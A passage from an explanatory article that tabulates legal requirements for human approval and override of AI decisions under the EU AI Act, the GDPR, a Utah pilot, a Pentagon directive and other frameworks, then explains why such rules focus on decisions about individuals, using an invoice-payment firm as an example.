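| AI Act, Article 14, in general | Yes, from December 2027 | No, but someone must be able to override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 14, on biometric matches | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, and normally two people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes for significant decisions about a person, unless an exception applies |
| Utah pilot, stage 1 | Yes, by agreement with the company | Yes |
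| Utah pilot, stages 2 and 3 | Yes, by agreement with the company | No |
| Pentagon directive | Yes, within the department | No |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons | Only commits countries to more talks | No |
| American and Chinese statements | No | Unclear |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet written | Unclear |

The strict rules cover narrow decisions about an identifiable person, such as whether the police have matched the right face or whether a patient should have a drug. A mistake can hurt that person badly, and a short delay usually does little harm. Legislators have been much less willing to require human approval where an agent takes thousands of small steps, or where a military thinks waiting could lose a battle.

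None of these rules would require the firm with the invoice system to keep its clerk. Paying suppliers is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the GDPR doesn't protect companies that send invoices. The firm's main reason to require approval is that it would bear the loss from a bad payment.
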